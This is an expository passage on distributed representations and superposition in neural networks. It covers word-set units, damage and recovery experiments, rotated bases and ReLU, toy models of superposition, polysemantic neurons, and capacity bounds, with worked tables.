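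One solution is to give each word its own unit. Hinton and colleagues point out that it is enough to have units for the pairs "wi" and "le", along with the unit for a final "g". With a weight of 1 from each of the three and a threshold of 1.5, the decision unit gets every string right:

| String | "wi" | "le" | Final "g" | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wig | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| leg | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
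| weg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lig | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wir | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ler | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lir | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair units are pattern detectors in the sense of the previous section. The "wi" unit computes "w AND i", and we can tell what it detects without looking at the rest of the layer. It is also less distributed than it seems, because it helps to represent two strings, "wig" and "wir", but only "wig" is a word. In this vocabulary, it therefore works almost like a unit for "wig". It would help to represent several words only if the language also had words such as "win" and "wit".

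### Twenty words and a damaged network

Hinton and colleagues set out to show that shared units can link spellings to meanings, even though this task looks like the best case for local units. The spellings "cat" and "cab" are similar but their meanings are not, which is a problem for distributed networks because they tend to give similar patterns similar effects. A network with one unit per word avoids this problem because the two meanings cannot interfere.

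Their proposal uses word-set units, each of which comes on for a set of words that share part of their spelling. Suppose one unit comes on for words that start with "ca" and another for words that end with "at". The "ca" unit supports every feature of the meanings of "cat" and "cab", such as "animal", "furry", "vehicle" and "for hire". The "at" unit supports the features of "cat" and "hat", such as "animal", "furry" and "clothing". The word "cat" turns on both units, and a meaning unit comes on only if every active word-set unit supports it, which leaves "animal" and "furry". But if "man-made" is a feature of both "cab" and "hat", the "man-made" unit will also come on for "cat". These errors are rarer when each word turns on more word-set units and when few words share each feature, and Hinton and colleagues give a formula for how often they occur.

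They then trained a network to learn its own weights for a task of this kind. It had 30 letter units (ten possible letters for each of three positions), 20 word-set units and 30 meaning units. They gave each of 20 three-letter strings a random meaning, in which each meaning unit had a 0.2 chance of being on. The meaning units also had connections to one another, which could move a nearly correct pattern closer to a familiar one. After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

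Hinton and colleagues next removed single word-set units. This usually made several words slightly less reliable, and did not wipe out any one word. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network made 140 errors. A network with 20 local units, one per word, would have lost one of its 20 words completely, causing about 500 errors in 10,000 tests. The local network would have needed no more units for this task, so the benefit of the distributed network here was resistance to damage rather than using fewer units. Giving every word two local units could provide similar protection, but would require 20 more units.

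In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, in which a person may see the word "peach" and say "apricot". In both cases, processing seems to get close to the right meaning and then settle on a neighbouring one. But the network settles because of the connections between its meaning units, so a network with local word units and the same meaning layer might make similar mistakes if damage weakened a word unit without destroying it. These errors are therefore only weak evidence for distributed word units.

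Hinton and colleagues got better evidence from another experiment, in which they added random noise to all the connections of the word-set units. This reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was below 99.9% because they made the network respond faster.) When retrained, the network improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. It even improved on words left out of the retraining, although the random pairings gave it no way to work out one word's meaning from the others. Each weight helps to store many words, so retraining on some words moves the weights back towards their values before the damage, which the omitted words also need.

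Hinton and colleagues call this recovery a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it. The recovery was strong when the retraining left out two of the twenty words, but when it left out five, the network got slightly worse at those five.

These experiments show that the network used many units for each word and reused each unit across many words. They give little evidence about whether a person could name what a unit stands for, because the strings and their meanings were random and so contained no natural categories for the network to learn. A network trained on real words or animals does have such categories to learn.

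### What Hinton and colleagues claimed for a single unit

Hinton and colleagues gave each unit a microfeature, which is already a kind of meaning. They wrote that when units respond to large, overlapping regions of space, each active unit is "less specific in its meaning" but the combination is far more specific. They also advised modellers to make a unit stand for a group of items rather than one, as long as knowing that an item is in the group helps predict its other properties. "Ape" is a good choice by this standard because apes share many other properties, while a random collection of animals is a bad one.

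They were more sceptical about how much an observer learns from labels. They accepted that local units make it easier for the person who built a network to know what its parts stand for, but warned that the resulting feeling of understanding can be an illusion if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions. This is a fair answer to the argument that localist models are clearer, because someone can know the name of every unit without knowing what the network will do. Elsewhere in the same book, they described the units of a distributed representation as standing for small, feature-like things and treated the whole pattern as the level at which analysis is meaningful, which does not imply that the units have no meaning.

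They also did not present distributed representations as a rival to every older theory. Rogers and McClelland (2014) recount in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25* that most cognitive psychologists from the late 1950s through the 1970s thought of the mind as a system that applies rules to symbols. For example, a rule for the past tense takes a verb and adds an ending, while a separate memory holds exceptions such as "went". This division fits badly with verbs like "keep", whose past tense "kept" changes the vowel but still has a version of the regular ending.

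Hinton and colleagues wrote that it is more useful to see distributed representations as one way of implementing such symbolic schemes in parallel networks, and wrong to see them as an alternative. But they added that these networks have abilities, such as automatic generalisation, that symbolic theories do not easily capture, so those theories may describe only the coarse features of what the network does.

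### How later writers made the claim stronger

Two years later, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky turned this proviso into a thesis in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988). He distinguished consciously following rules, as a student does when working through a physics problem step by step, from intuition, which covers most skilled behaviour. He proposed that the concepts people consciously use correspond, in the system behind intuition, to complex patterns over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He called the activities of single units "subsymbols" because together they make up what a symbolic theory treats as one symbol.

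Smolensky argued that units in a network must have more complicated meanings than the symbols in a symbolic theory, to make up for their simpler operations. Symbolic theories can use simple meanings, roughly those of words, because they permit almost any operation on their symbols. Units in a network can do little more than add up weighted inputs and transform the sum. If each unit also stood for an ordinary concept, he argued, the network could do little more than pass activity between associated ideas, which is not enough to answer questions or judge grammar.

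Smolensky therefore rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. He wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he was describing if valid network models turned out to implement such programs exactly. He held that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally possible only at the level of units and connections, and that accounts in terms of ordinary concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate. This differs from the 1986 position partly in emphasis, since Hinton and colleagues also expected symbolic descriptions to be approximate. But they presented their networks as a way to carry out symbolic theories, whereas Smolensky presented his as a replacement for those theories at the level of exact explanation.

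Even so, Smolensky's units can still mean something individually. In one of his examples, a model that turns English verbs into their past tense, the input units stand for properties of sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Hardly anyone thinks about speech in these terms, but a phonetician can understand the label without knowing what the other units are doing. The modellers could label the units this way because they had borrowed the features from linguistics. Smolensky acknowledged that there was not yet a systematic way to decide which features units should represent, and he hoped that researchers would learn more by analysing what networks develop through training.

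The linguist Jeffrey Elman studied networks that learn to predict the next word in a sentence. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), he gave two main objections to assigning one unit to each concept. First, a sentence with several clauses has several subjects, and nobody can say in advance how many "subject" units a network will need. Second, language does not divide neatly into items. "Apple pie", for example, behaves like a single word in some ways but not in others.

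Elman admitted that distributed representations are harder to understand than local ones, but he did not think they were impossible to analyse. He had earlier trained a network on simple two- and three-word sentences, using word codes that contained no information about the words' categories. The network nevertheless developed patterns that separated nouns from verbs, and living things from other things. Elman and others found such structure by comparing whole activation vectors, for example by grouping words that produced similar vectors.

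*A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) collects statements by Thorpe and Plate that single units cannot be read on their own. Thorpe, who devised the codes for coloured shapes, wrote in 1995 that an observer can read single units directly in a local code, but that in a distributed one they "cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units". In 2002, Plate called this property equivalent to the usual definition of a distributed representation, which makes the claim true by definition. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) more carefully describes what usually happens when people inspect such networks, stating that distributed representations "typically" prevent an observer from getting interpretable information from single hidden units (those between input and output).

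### Vague, or dependent on other units?

Plate's equivalence fails for the 1981 model of reading, whose letter layer represents words in a distributed way. If the unit for an initial "t" is active, an observer can still tell that the word begins with "t", regardless of the other units' activity.

Roy uses the same model to reach a different conclusion. He argues that because local and distributed models can have the same structure, they differ only in whether single units have a meaning on their own. On this definition the letter units are local, since they have labels. But the definition leaves out the relation between units and words, which determines how the network generalises and what it loses when a unit fails. It is clearer to keep the 1986 definition and ask separately whether an observer can interpret a layer's units one at a time.

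That depends on how the units combine. In the word-set example, the "ca" unit indicates that the word starts with "ca", so the word could be "cat" or "cab". If the "at" unit is also on, the word is "cat". The second unit narrows the possibilities, but the "ca" unit still has the same vague meaning, which does not depend on the other units. Hinton and colleagues were describing this kind of code when they wrote that a network encodes an item as the intersection of the sets that its active units stand for.

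The dense code for coloured shapes behaves differently. Its unit A gives no information about shape by itself, but it does when combined with unit C:

| | A is on | A is off |
|---|---|---|
| C is off | triangle or square | circle or star |
| C is on | circle or star | triangle or square |

Activity in A rules out circles and stars when C is off, and triangles and squares when C is on. What A indicates about shape therefore depends on C, so Thorpe's statement is correct for this code. But A also has a meaning that does not depend on C, because the same eight objects always turn it on. Its meaning depends on other units if the observer wants to know an object's shape, but not if the observer only wants to know whether the object is one of those eight.

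That a unit's effect on later units depends on its neighbours doesn't show that its meaning does too. In the "wig" network, the final "g" unit turns on the decision unit only in combination with "wi" or "le". The effect of a local unit also depends on other units, since a unit for "cat" may lose to a more active unit for "cot". This dependence comes from using thresholds and competition, and it occurs with every kind of code.

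Someone inspecting a trained network can check for a reversal by sorting the inputs by whether a second unit is on or off, then testing whether the proposed label for the first unit fits both groups. The label "begins with ca" would pass this test, but any claim about A and shape would fail. Checking every case is impractical because a layer of a thousand units has 499,500 pairs, and a reversal can also depend on three or more units together.

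There is some reason to expect such reversals to be uncommon for properties that a network uses. To tell from A and C whether an object is a triangle or a square, a later unit would have to compute "exactly one of A and C", which no single threshold unit can do. The network would need an extra layer to recover the shape before acting on it. If a unit always favours the same shapes, a single connection from it is enough.

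## The view that concepts are directions in activation space

A unit in the next layer usually depends on more than one connection, and its weighted sum measures how far the activation vector extends in one direction. The direction view holds that researchers should look for concepts in these sums. It shares the detector view's idea that a layer has simple components with their own meanings, and the pattern view's idea that a concept usually involves many units.

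### Adding features together

The direction view usually comes with an additive model of a layer. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, one for each unit. Each feature also has a value on every input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

activation vector = (value 1 × direction 1) + (value 2 × direction 2) + …

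*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features. A French text that mentions a dog would produce the sum of the French direction, the dog direction and the directions of its other features.

A later unit reads a feature's value by using the numbers in that feature's direction as its weights. The result is exact if every direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. If two directions are not at right angles, the reading for one feature also includes part of the other's value, which is called interference.

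Olah mentions a well-known early example from 2013, in which Mikolov and colleagues found that properties such as gender and plural number corresponded to different directions in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words.

### Changing the axes

Smolensky had already discussed the choice between units and directions in 1986, in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. He compared two sets of coordinates for the same network. The neural coordinates are the activations of the units, and the conceptual coordinates are the strengths of the patterns that represent concepts.

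A layer with two neurons shows how the two sets are related. Suppose that neuron 1 stands for "red" and neuron 2 for "round". Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives "red" the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "round" the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The last column shows what happens if each neuron then applies a ReLU, the common rule that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

| Object | Activations before the turn | Activations after the turn | After the turn and a ReLU |
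|---|---|---|---|
| Neither red nor round | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Round only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| Red and round | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 2 responds to red things and to round things. Neuron 1 goes up for red and down for round, so it stays at zero for an object that is both. The neurons would be confusing to examine one at a time, but without the ReLU the layer has lost no information. Redness is 0.71 times the sum of the two activations, and roundness is 0.71 times the difference, neuron 2 minus neuron 1.

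In a linear network, where every layer computes only weighted sums, such a turn need not change the network's output, because the next layer's weights can include the opposite turn. The neuron axes are therefore one of many equally good sets of axes, and the conceptual coordinates describe the network as well as the neural ones do.

The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. It would have changed nothing in the table before the turn, since no activation was negative. After the turn, it changes the activations for the round object, and the two sums now give that object a redness of 0.5 and a roundness of 0.5. The ReLU can also destroy information. An object with a roundness of 2 and no redness gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1.41). This is also the vector for an object that is red and round, so no later layer can distinguish the two objects.

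A set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way is now called a privileged basis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* where to find one in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer reads a running total, a vector called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Some of the layers contain neurons that each apply a ReLU or a similar function, and these neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, because no operation treats its axes differently from other directions.

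A single coordinate of the residual stream is an arbitrary direction, so there is little reason to expect it to mean anything on its own. A neuron with its own ReLU is a better candidate for individual interpretation. Its privileged basis favors features that line up with neurons, but other pressures during training can outweigh this.

### Two features in one unit

One such pressure is a shortage of room. A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has units, so a layer with a thousand units has room for a thousand. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Storing features in overlapping directions is called superposition.

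Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one unit. Suppose each feature appears in a tenth of all texts, independently of the other. The unit has an activation of 1 for a French text, −1 for a text that mentions a dog, and 0 for a text with both features, because they cancel. A later unit recovers "French" by keeping the activation only if it is positive, and another recovers "dog" by reversing the sign and then doing the same.

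| Text | Share of texts | Activation | Reading for French | Reading for dog | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are present, so the average error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If the unit stored only "French" and the network always treated "dog" as absent, it would be wrong about every text with a dog, and the average error would be 0.1. The best constant guess for "dog", 0.1, reduces the error only to 0.09.

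Sharing a unit gives a lower error because the features are sparse. If each feature were present in one text in a hundred, the shared unit's error would be 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for leaving out "dog". If each were present in half the texts, both schemes would have an error of 0.5, and if the features were more common than that, sharing would be worse.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that without it, a weighted sum can account for at most half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. When each feature is present in a tenth of texts, the best such formula for "French" is 0.1 plus half the activation, which gives 0.6 for a French text with no dog and −0.4 for an English text with one. With the ReLU, the readings in the table account for 89% of the variation. So a researcher who gets a poor score when predicting a feature's value with a weighted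 sum cannot conclude that the layer lacks the feature. Adding a threshold helps a good deal, since "activation above 0.5" picks out every French text that doesn't mention a dog.

### Three colours in a plane

Three features can share two units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with the red, green and blue light that makes up the colours on a screen. If red and blue each have their own unit, no unit is left for green. All three fit if they are represented as directions 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit then stands for a single colour. The first goes up for red and down for green and blue, and the second goes up for green and down for blue.

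Each direction has an overlap of −0.5 with the other two, so the reading for a colour is its own amount minus half of the other two amounts. A ReLU then removes negative readings:

| Colour | Red, green, blue | Activations | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Orange | 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, 0 |
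| White | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when only one colour is present, but they can be too low when there are two. For orange, the green reading is 0, even though orange contains green. The activations still contain the information, so the error comes from the method of reading. If at least one colour is always absent, taking the three readings before the ReLU, subtracting the smallest from each, and multiplying the results by two thirds gives the right amounts. For orange, the readings of 0.75, 0 and −0.75 become 1, 0.5 and 0.

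No method can recover the amounts when all three colours are present. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so white gives the same activations as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) also gives the same activations as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), which is the same red with two thirds of each colour added. The code can represent three features only if inputs never combine all of them.

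These examples show why Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions, taken from Prieto and colleagues. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's, and a single method of reading must recover every feature to within a chosen error. The two neurons turned by 45 degrees fail the first condition, although both are polysemantic. The three colours meet the first condition, but meet the second only if mixtures of all three are rare enough.

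### The toy models of 2022

The current idea of superposition goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. The examples above show that a network could store features this way, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce such a scheme on its own.

They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values through a layer with fewer units than features, and then to rebuild the list. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write the whole model as

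rebuilt values = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, and each column of the weight table W is one feature's direction, so Wx is the activation vector. Multiplying by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives the reading for each feature. The list b adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU. Training adjusted W and b to make the rebuilt values as close as possible to x.

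Elhage and colleagues varied how often each feature was present (its sparsity) and how much errors on it counted (its importance). Shi and colleagues report that the trained networks gave some features their own dimension, put others in shared dimensions, and dropped the rest. How a feature was treated depended on its sparsity and importance. The directions of features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

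Five features arranged in a pentagon show what the constant b is for. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also produces readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the positive ones. With a constant of −0.31, the false readings fall to zero, but the true one falls to 0.69. The network can scale up its weights so that a value of 1 comes out as 1 again. Values below 0.31 still disappear, because the constant makes them negative and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

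Other training set-ups produce different arrangements. In a comment published with the 2022 study, Tom McGrath analysed two features sharing one dimension, without the constant b. If both features are common and important, the network can give them the same direction rather than opposite ones. It then stores only their sum and estimates each as half of it, which is exactly right when both are present and half right when only one is. Shi and colleagues add that a similar model with a different training objective tends to put many features in one large shared block, whereas the 2022 model forms small shapes. Features that often occur together can also form clusters or rings. The particular shapes are therefore weak evidence about what a language model does.

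The broader result is more useful because it shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and dimensions are limited. But in a toy model, the researchers choose the features and can look up their directions in W. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model and their directions, so Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work in which the vector for "tie" was a sum of several more basic directions, the most important of which were close to words for clothing and words for competition records.

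### Composition and superposition compete

Olah argues that people use "distributed representation" for two different strategies. One is composition, which represents a thing by combining features shared with other things. For example, the property code for coloured shapes represents a green square by turning on "green" and "square". The other is superposition, which stores more features than there are units by letting their patterns overlap. Olah counts the dense code, which represents sixteen objects with four units, as the extreme case. He treats rotating the axes as a third, trivial sense of "distributed" and sets it aside, because it leaves the geometry unchanged.

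The two strategies use the same limited set of patterns, so the more freely features can combine, the fewer of them a group of units can represent. Ten on-off units have 1,024 patterns, and each combination of features needs its own. If features can combine freely, ten features use all 1,024. If only one feature can be present at a time, the units can represent 1,023 features, with one pattern left for when none is present. If up to two can be present at a time, the limit is 44 features, since 45 would need 1,036 patterns.

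Writers often credit distributed representations with good generalisation and room for more concepts than units. Olah points out that the generalisation comes from composition and the extra room from superposition. In the chimpanzee example, a fact about one ape spread to gorillas because both patterns included the units for "ape". In the property code, a fact about green squares would similarly spread to other green things and other squares. In the dense code, such a fact would attach to unit C and spread to everything else that turns C on, so it would reach a black triangle as strongly as a green star.

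The dense code also fails to give different mixtures distinct representations. In the property code, a purple square could turn on "red" and "blue" halfway. In the dense code, the point halfway between the red square (0111) and the blue square (1101) is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), which is also halfway between the green circle (0101) and the black circle (1111). A later layer could not tell which mixture it was.

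Networks can mix the two strategies because most combinations of features rarely occur. A text may be about dogs, tax law or volcanoes, but seldom about all three. The network can use the patterns that such combinations would have needed to represent other features. Thorpe's semi-distributed code works this way. Its patterns for different colours overlap, as do its patterns for different shapes, which does little harm as long as an object has only one colour and one shape. The code can still represent any colour with any shape.

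Composition makes a network easier to inspect. A layer that combines features has a huge number of possible states, but an observer can understand them through a much shorter list of features. Superposition makes this list longer than the number of units and harder to find.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons, because a layer that holds more features than it has neurons can't give each feature a neuron of its own. Polysemantic neurons are often cited as evidence for superposition, but they don't prove it, because neurons can respond to several features for other reasons, such as when the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes.

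Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that a neuron can also come to represent several features by accident, even in a network with at least as many neurons as features. As Shi and colleagues explain, the random weights at the start of training can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Such accidents need not be rare. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would have no feature.

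Some neurons may only look polysemantic, because a unit can respond to a single property that people have no word for, as the section on detectors explained. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts.

Finding neurons with several labels each therefore does not establish superposition. Shi and colleagues ask for stronger evidence, such as a method that recovers more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. The cause of the multiple labels also matters for anyone hoping to build networks that are easier to interpret. Adding neurons helps when a layer has too few dimensions for its features, but not when the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. It also makes accidental sharing less common, though it does not rule it out.

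### Features that are not single directions

Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The strong version is that directions are the best description of every concept, and the weak version is that this is true of some. They consider the weak version well supported, because researchers have read many concepts from single directions and changed a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. They report substantial evidence against the strong version, including features that interact nonlinearly and concepts that span several dimensions.

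The days of the week show why one direction may not be enough. Monday comes right after Sunday, but if the days lie along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two are the furthest apart. Using a separate direction for each day would avoid this but leave out their order. A circle in a plane keeps the order and puts Sunday next to Monday. The circle still fits the additive model in a sense, because two directions span the plane, but neither direction means much without the other, so they have to be read together. The objection is therefore mainly to reading directions one at a time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that researchers can extend methods based on sparse sums to find features with several dimensions.

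A sum also leaves out how things relate to one another. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck. This is the same binding problem as with the yellow triangle and the blue circle.

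Networks could solve it by transforming each vector according to its role before adding them. If A transforms the vector for the animal on top and B the vector for the animal underneath, the two scenes become A(duck) + B(capybara) and A(capybara) + B(duck), which are different vectors. The result is still a sum of directions, but each animal now has two directions, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. A search for features would find "duck" twice, or three times if the network stored lists of three things.

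Echoes could mislead someone trying to change a network's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. A researcher looking for a direction that signals toxic text examines only harmless words that come right after toxic ones, and so finds the echo, a transformed copy of the toxicity direction. Removing that copy might do little to make the text less toxic if later layers rely mostly on the original. Wattenberg and Viégas say it is an open question whether real networks produce echoes in this way.

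Even where the additive model holds, the activation vectors may not show which directions are the features. In the layer with two neurons, suppose that redness and roundness vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. The activation vectors then form a round cloud, and any two perpendicular directions describe it equally well. If most objects are either red or round and few are both, the vectors instead gather along two lines, which are the feature directions. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activation vectors from a few directions at a time, rely on features being sparse in this way. They can find meaningful directions even in a layer without superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out, so their success doesn't prove that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

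## How much each scheme can store, and at what cost

Nobody knows how many features a trained language model holds, but mathematicians can calculate how many a layer of a given size could hold. That number depends on how many features are active at once, how a later layer or a researcher reads them, and how much error is acceptable. The first calculations of this kind were about representing the position of a dot, which is simpler than language.

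### Large zones locate a dot better than small ones

Hinton and colleagues asked how accurately a fixed number of units can represent a dot's position in a square. They measured accuracy by counting the different patterns of activity the dot produced as it moved across the square. They used on-off units because a unit with unlimited precision could store any amount of information in the digits of its activation.

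With 10,000 units, a local code can divide the square into 100 rows and 100 columns and give each cell its own unit. The dot passes through 100 cells on its way across, so the accuracy is 100, the square root of the number of units. In a space with D dimensions, the accuracy is the Dth root. An edge that stops at some point in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so a million units would divide each of the six dimensions into ten steps.

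Coarse coding replaces the cells with larger, overlapping circular zones of the same radius r, with their centres scattered at random. Each unit comes on when the dot is in its zone, so one dot turns on many units. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The dot crosses two edges for every zone it passes through, and it passes through every zone whose centre lies within r of its path. These centres lie in a strip 2r wide. With n units, the number of centres in the strip is proportional to n × r, and so is the accuracy.

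If the radius is a twentieth of the square's side, the strip covers a tenth of the square and contains about 1,000 of the 10,000 centres. The dot then produces about 2,000 patterns:

| Code with 10,000 units | Units that one dot turns on | Patterns on the way across |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per cell | 1 | 100 |
| Zones with a radius of 0.05 | about 79 | about 2,000 |
| Zones with a radius of 0.1 | about 314 | about 4,000 |
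| 5,000 units for columns and 5,000 for rows | 2 | 5,000 |

The code in the last row is the most accurate for one dot but fails when there are two, because the active units do not show which column goes with which row.

In a space with D dimensions, the strip becomes a tube around the dot's path. The size of the tube's cross-section is proportional to r multiplied by itself D − 1 times, which gives the general result:

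accuracy is proportional to n × r^(D−1)

In one dimension, accuracy does not depend on the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. With a million units, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the number of patterns along each dimension from about 105 to about 3,370.

Each unit with a large zone locates the dot only roughly, but the dot must lie inside the zones of all the active units and outside those of all the inactive ones, which leaves a very small region. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a feature anywhere in a large area. Hinton and colleagues suggested that these large areas might serve to pinpoint where the feature is, though many researchers took them as a step towards recognising things regardless of position.

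The gain comes from using each unit more often. A unit carries one bit of information if it is on half the time and much less if it is rarely on. In the local code, each unit is on for one position in 10,000 and carries about 0.0015 bits. With a radius of 0.05, each unit is on for about one position in 127 and carries about 0.07 bits.

### Where coarse coding breaks down

Coarse coding needs the features to be sparse. If several dots fall within the same zones, many different arrangements produce the same pattern. A coarse code can therefore locate one isolated dot very accurately but fail to separate two dots that are close together. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rough rule, making the zones about as wide as the distance between dots that are present together. If there are so many dots that the units of a local code would be on about half the time, larger zones only make the code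 worse.

Large zones also work well only when neighbouring dots need similar responses, because such dots turn on nearly the same units. They suit a network that turns an eye towards the dot, since a small change in position requires only a small change in the movement. But they don't suit a network that must respond to the black squares of a fine chessboard and ignore the white ones, because if the squares are much smaller than the zones, a weighted sum of the units hardly changes from one square to the next. Converting the code into one with small zones would solve this, but would require many more units.

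### How many words can share a unit

The same reasoning applies to items that do not lie in a space, with sets of items in place of zones. In the scheme that linked spellings to meanings, every active word-set unit could support the same wrong feature if each unit's set happened to include some other word with that feature.

Suppose that each word turns on u word-set units, each unit has w words in its set, and each feature belongs to a proportion p of all words. For a feature that the current word lacks, a given unit withholds its support only if the other w − 1 words in its set lack the feature too. If the words are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)^(w−1). The unit therefore supports the wrong feature with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1), and the chance that all u units do so is

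f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With one word in each set, f is zero, as it should be for a local code. For larger sets, suppose there are 1,000 possible features and each word has ten of them, so p is 0.01 and 990 features should stay off. The number of words for each unit in the layer is w/u, because each word uses u units and each unit serves w words:

| Active units per word, u | Words in each set, w | Words per unit in the layer | Chance f for one wrong feature | Wrong features per word |
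|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 9 × 10⁻²¹ | almost none |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 100 | 400 | 4 | 0.16 | 159 |
| 40 | 160 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

With sets of 200 words, the layer needs half as many units as a local code and makes about one error in every 2,000 words. With sets of 400, it turns on 159 wrong features for each word along with the ten right ones. About 98% of the wrong features belong to at least one word in a set that large, so each unit rules out very little. Errors depend on the size of the sets as well as the ratio of words to units, as the last row shows. With sets of 160 words and 40 active units per word, there are four words per unit, as with sets of 400, but only about one word in eight gets a wrong feature.

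The scheme fails when features are common. If each feature belonged to a tenth of all words instead of a hundredth, sets of 200 words would turn on nearly every wrong feature. But the formula overestimates the errors of trained networks because, as Hinton and colleagues point out, it leaves out the adjustment of individual weights and the connections among meaning units, both of which correct errors.

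### Reading many features at once

Researchers studying superposition now work on a more general version of this question. A layer with d units stores m features as directions, and at most k features are active on any input. They want to know how large d must be for every feature's value to be readable.

There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten active features from a million, so a layer needs at least 178 on-off units to give each choice its own pattern. For graded activations, results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to represent k active features out of m. But recovering the feature values then requires searching for those with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations, which takes much more computation than a weighted sum.

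Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the width needed to read every feature with a fixed weighted sum. For m features with k active at once, a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and a width proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k), which is nearly as large, is necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, but ten times as many active features require roughly a hundred times the width.

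The square comes from interference. Two random directions in a layer of d units typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 units. If 100 features are active and all their overlaps shift a reading in the same direction, the total error is 1, the value of a fully active feature. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take a million units. The logarithm comes from the fact that, among many pairs of features, some will overlap more than is typical.

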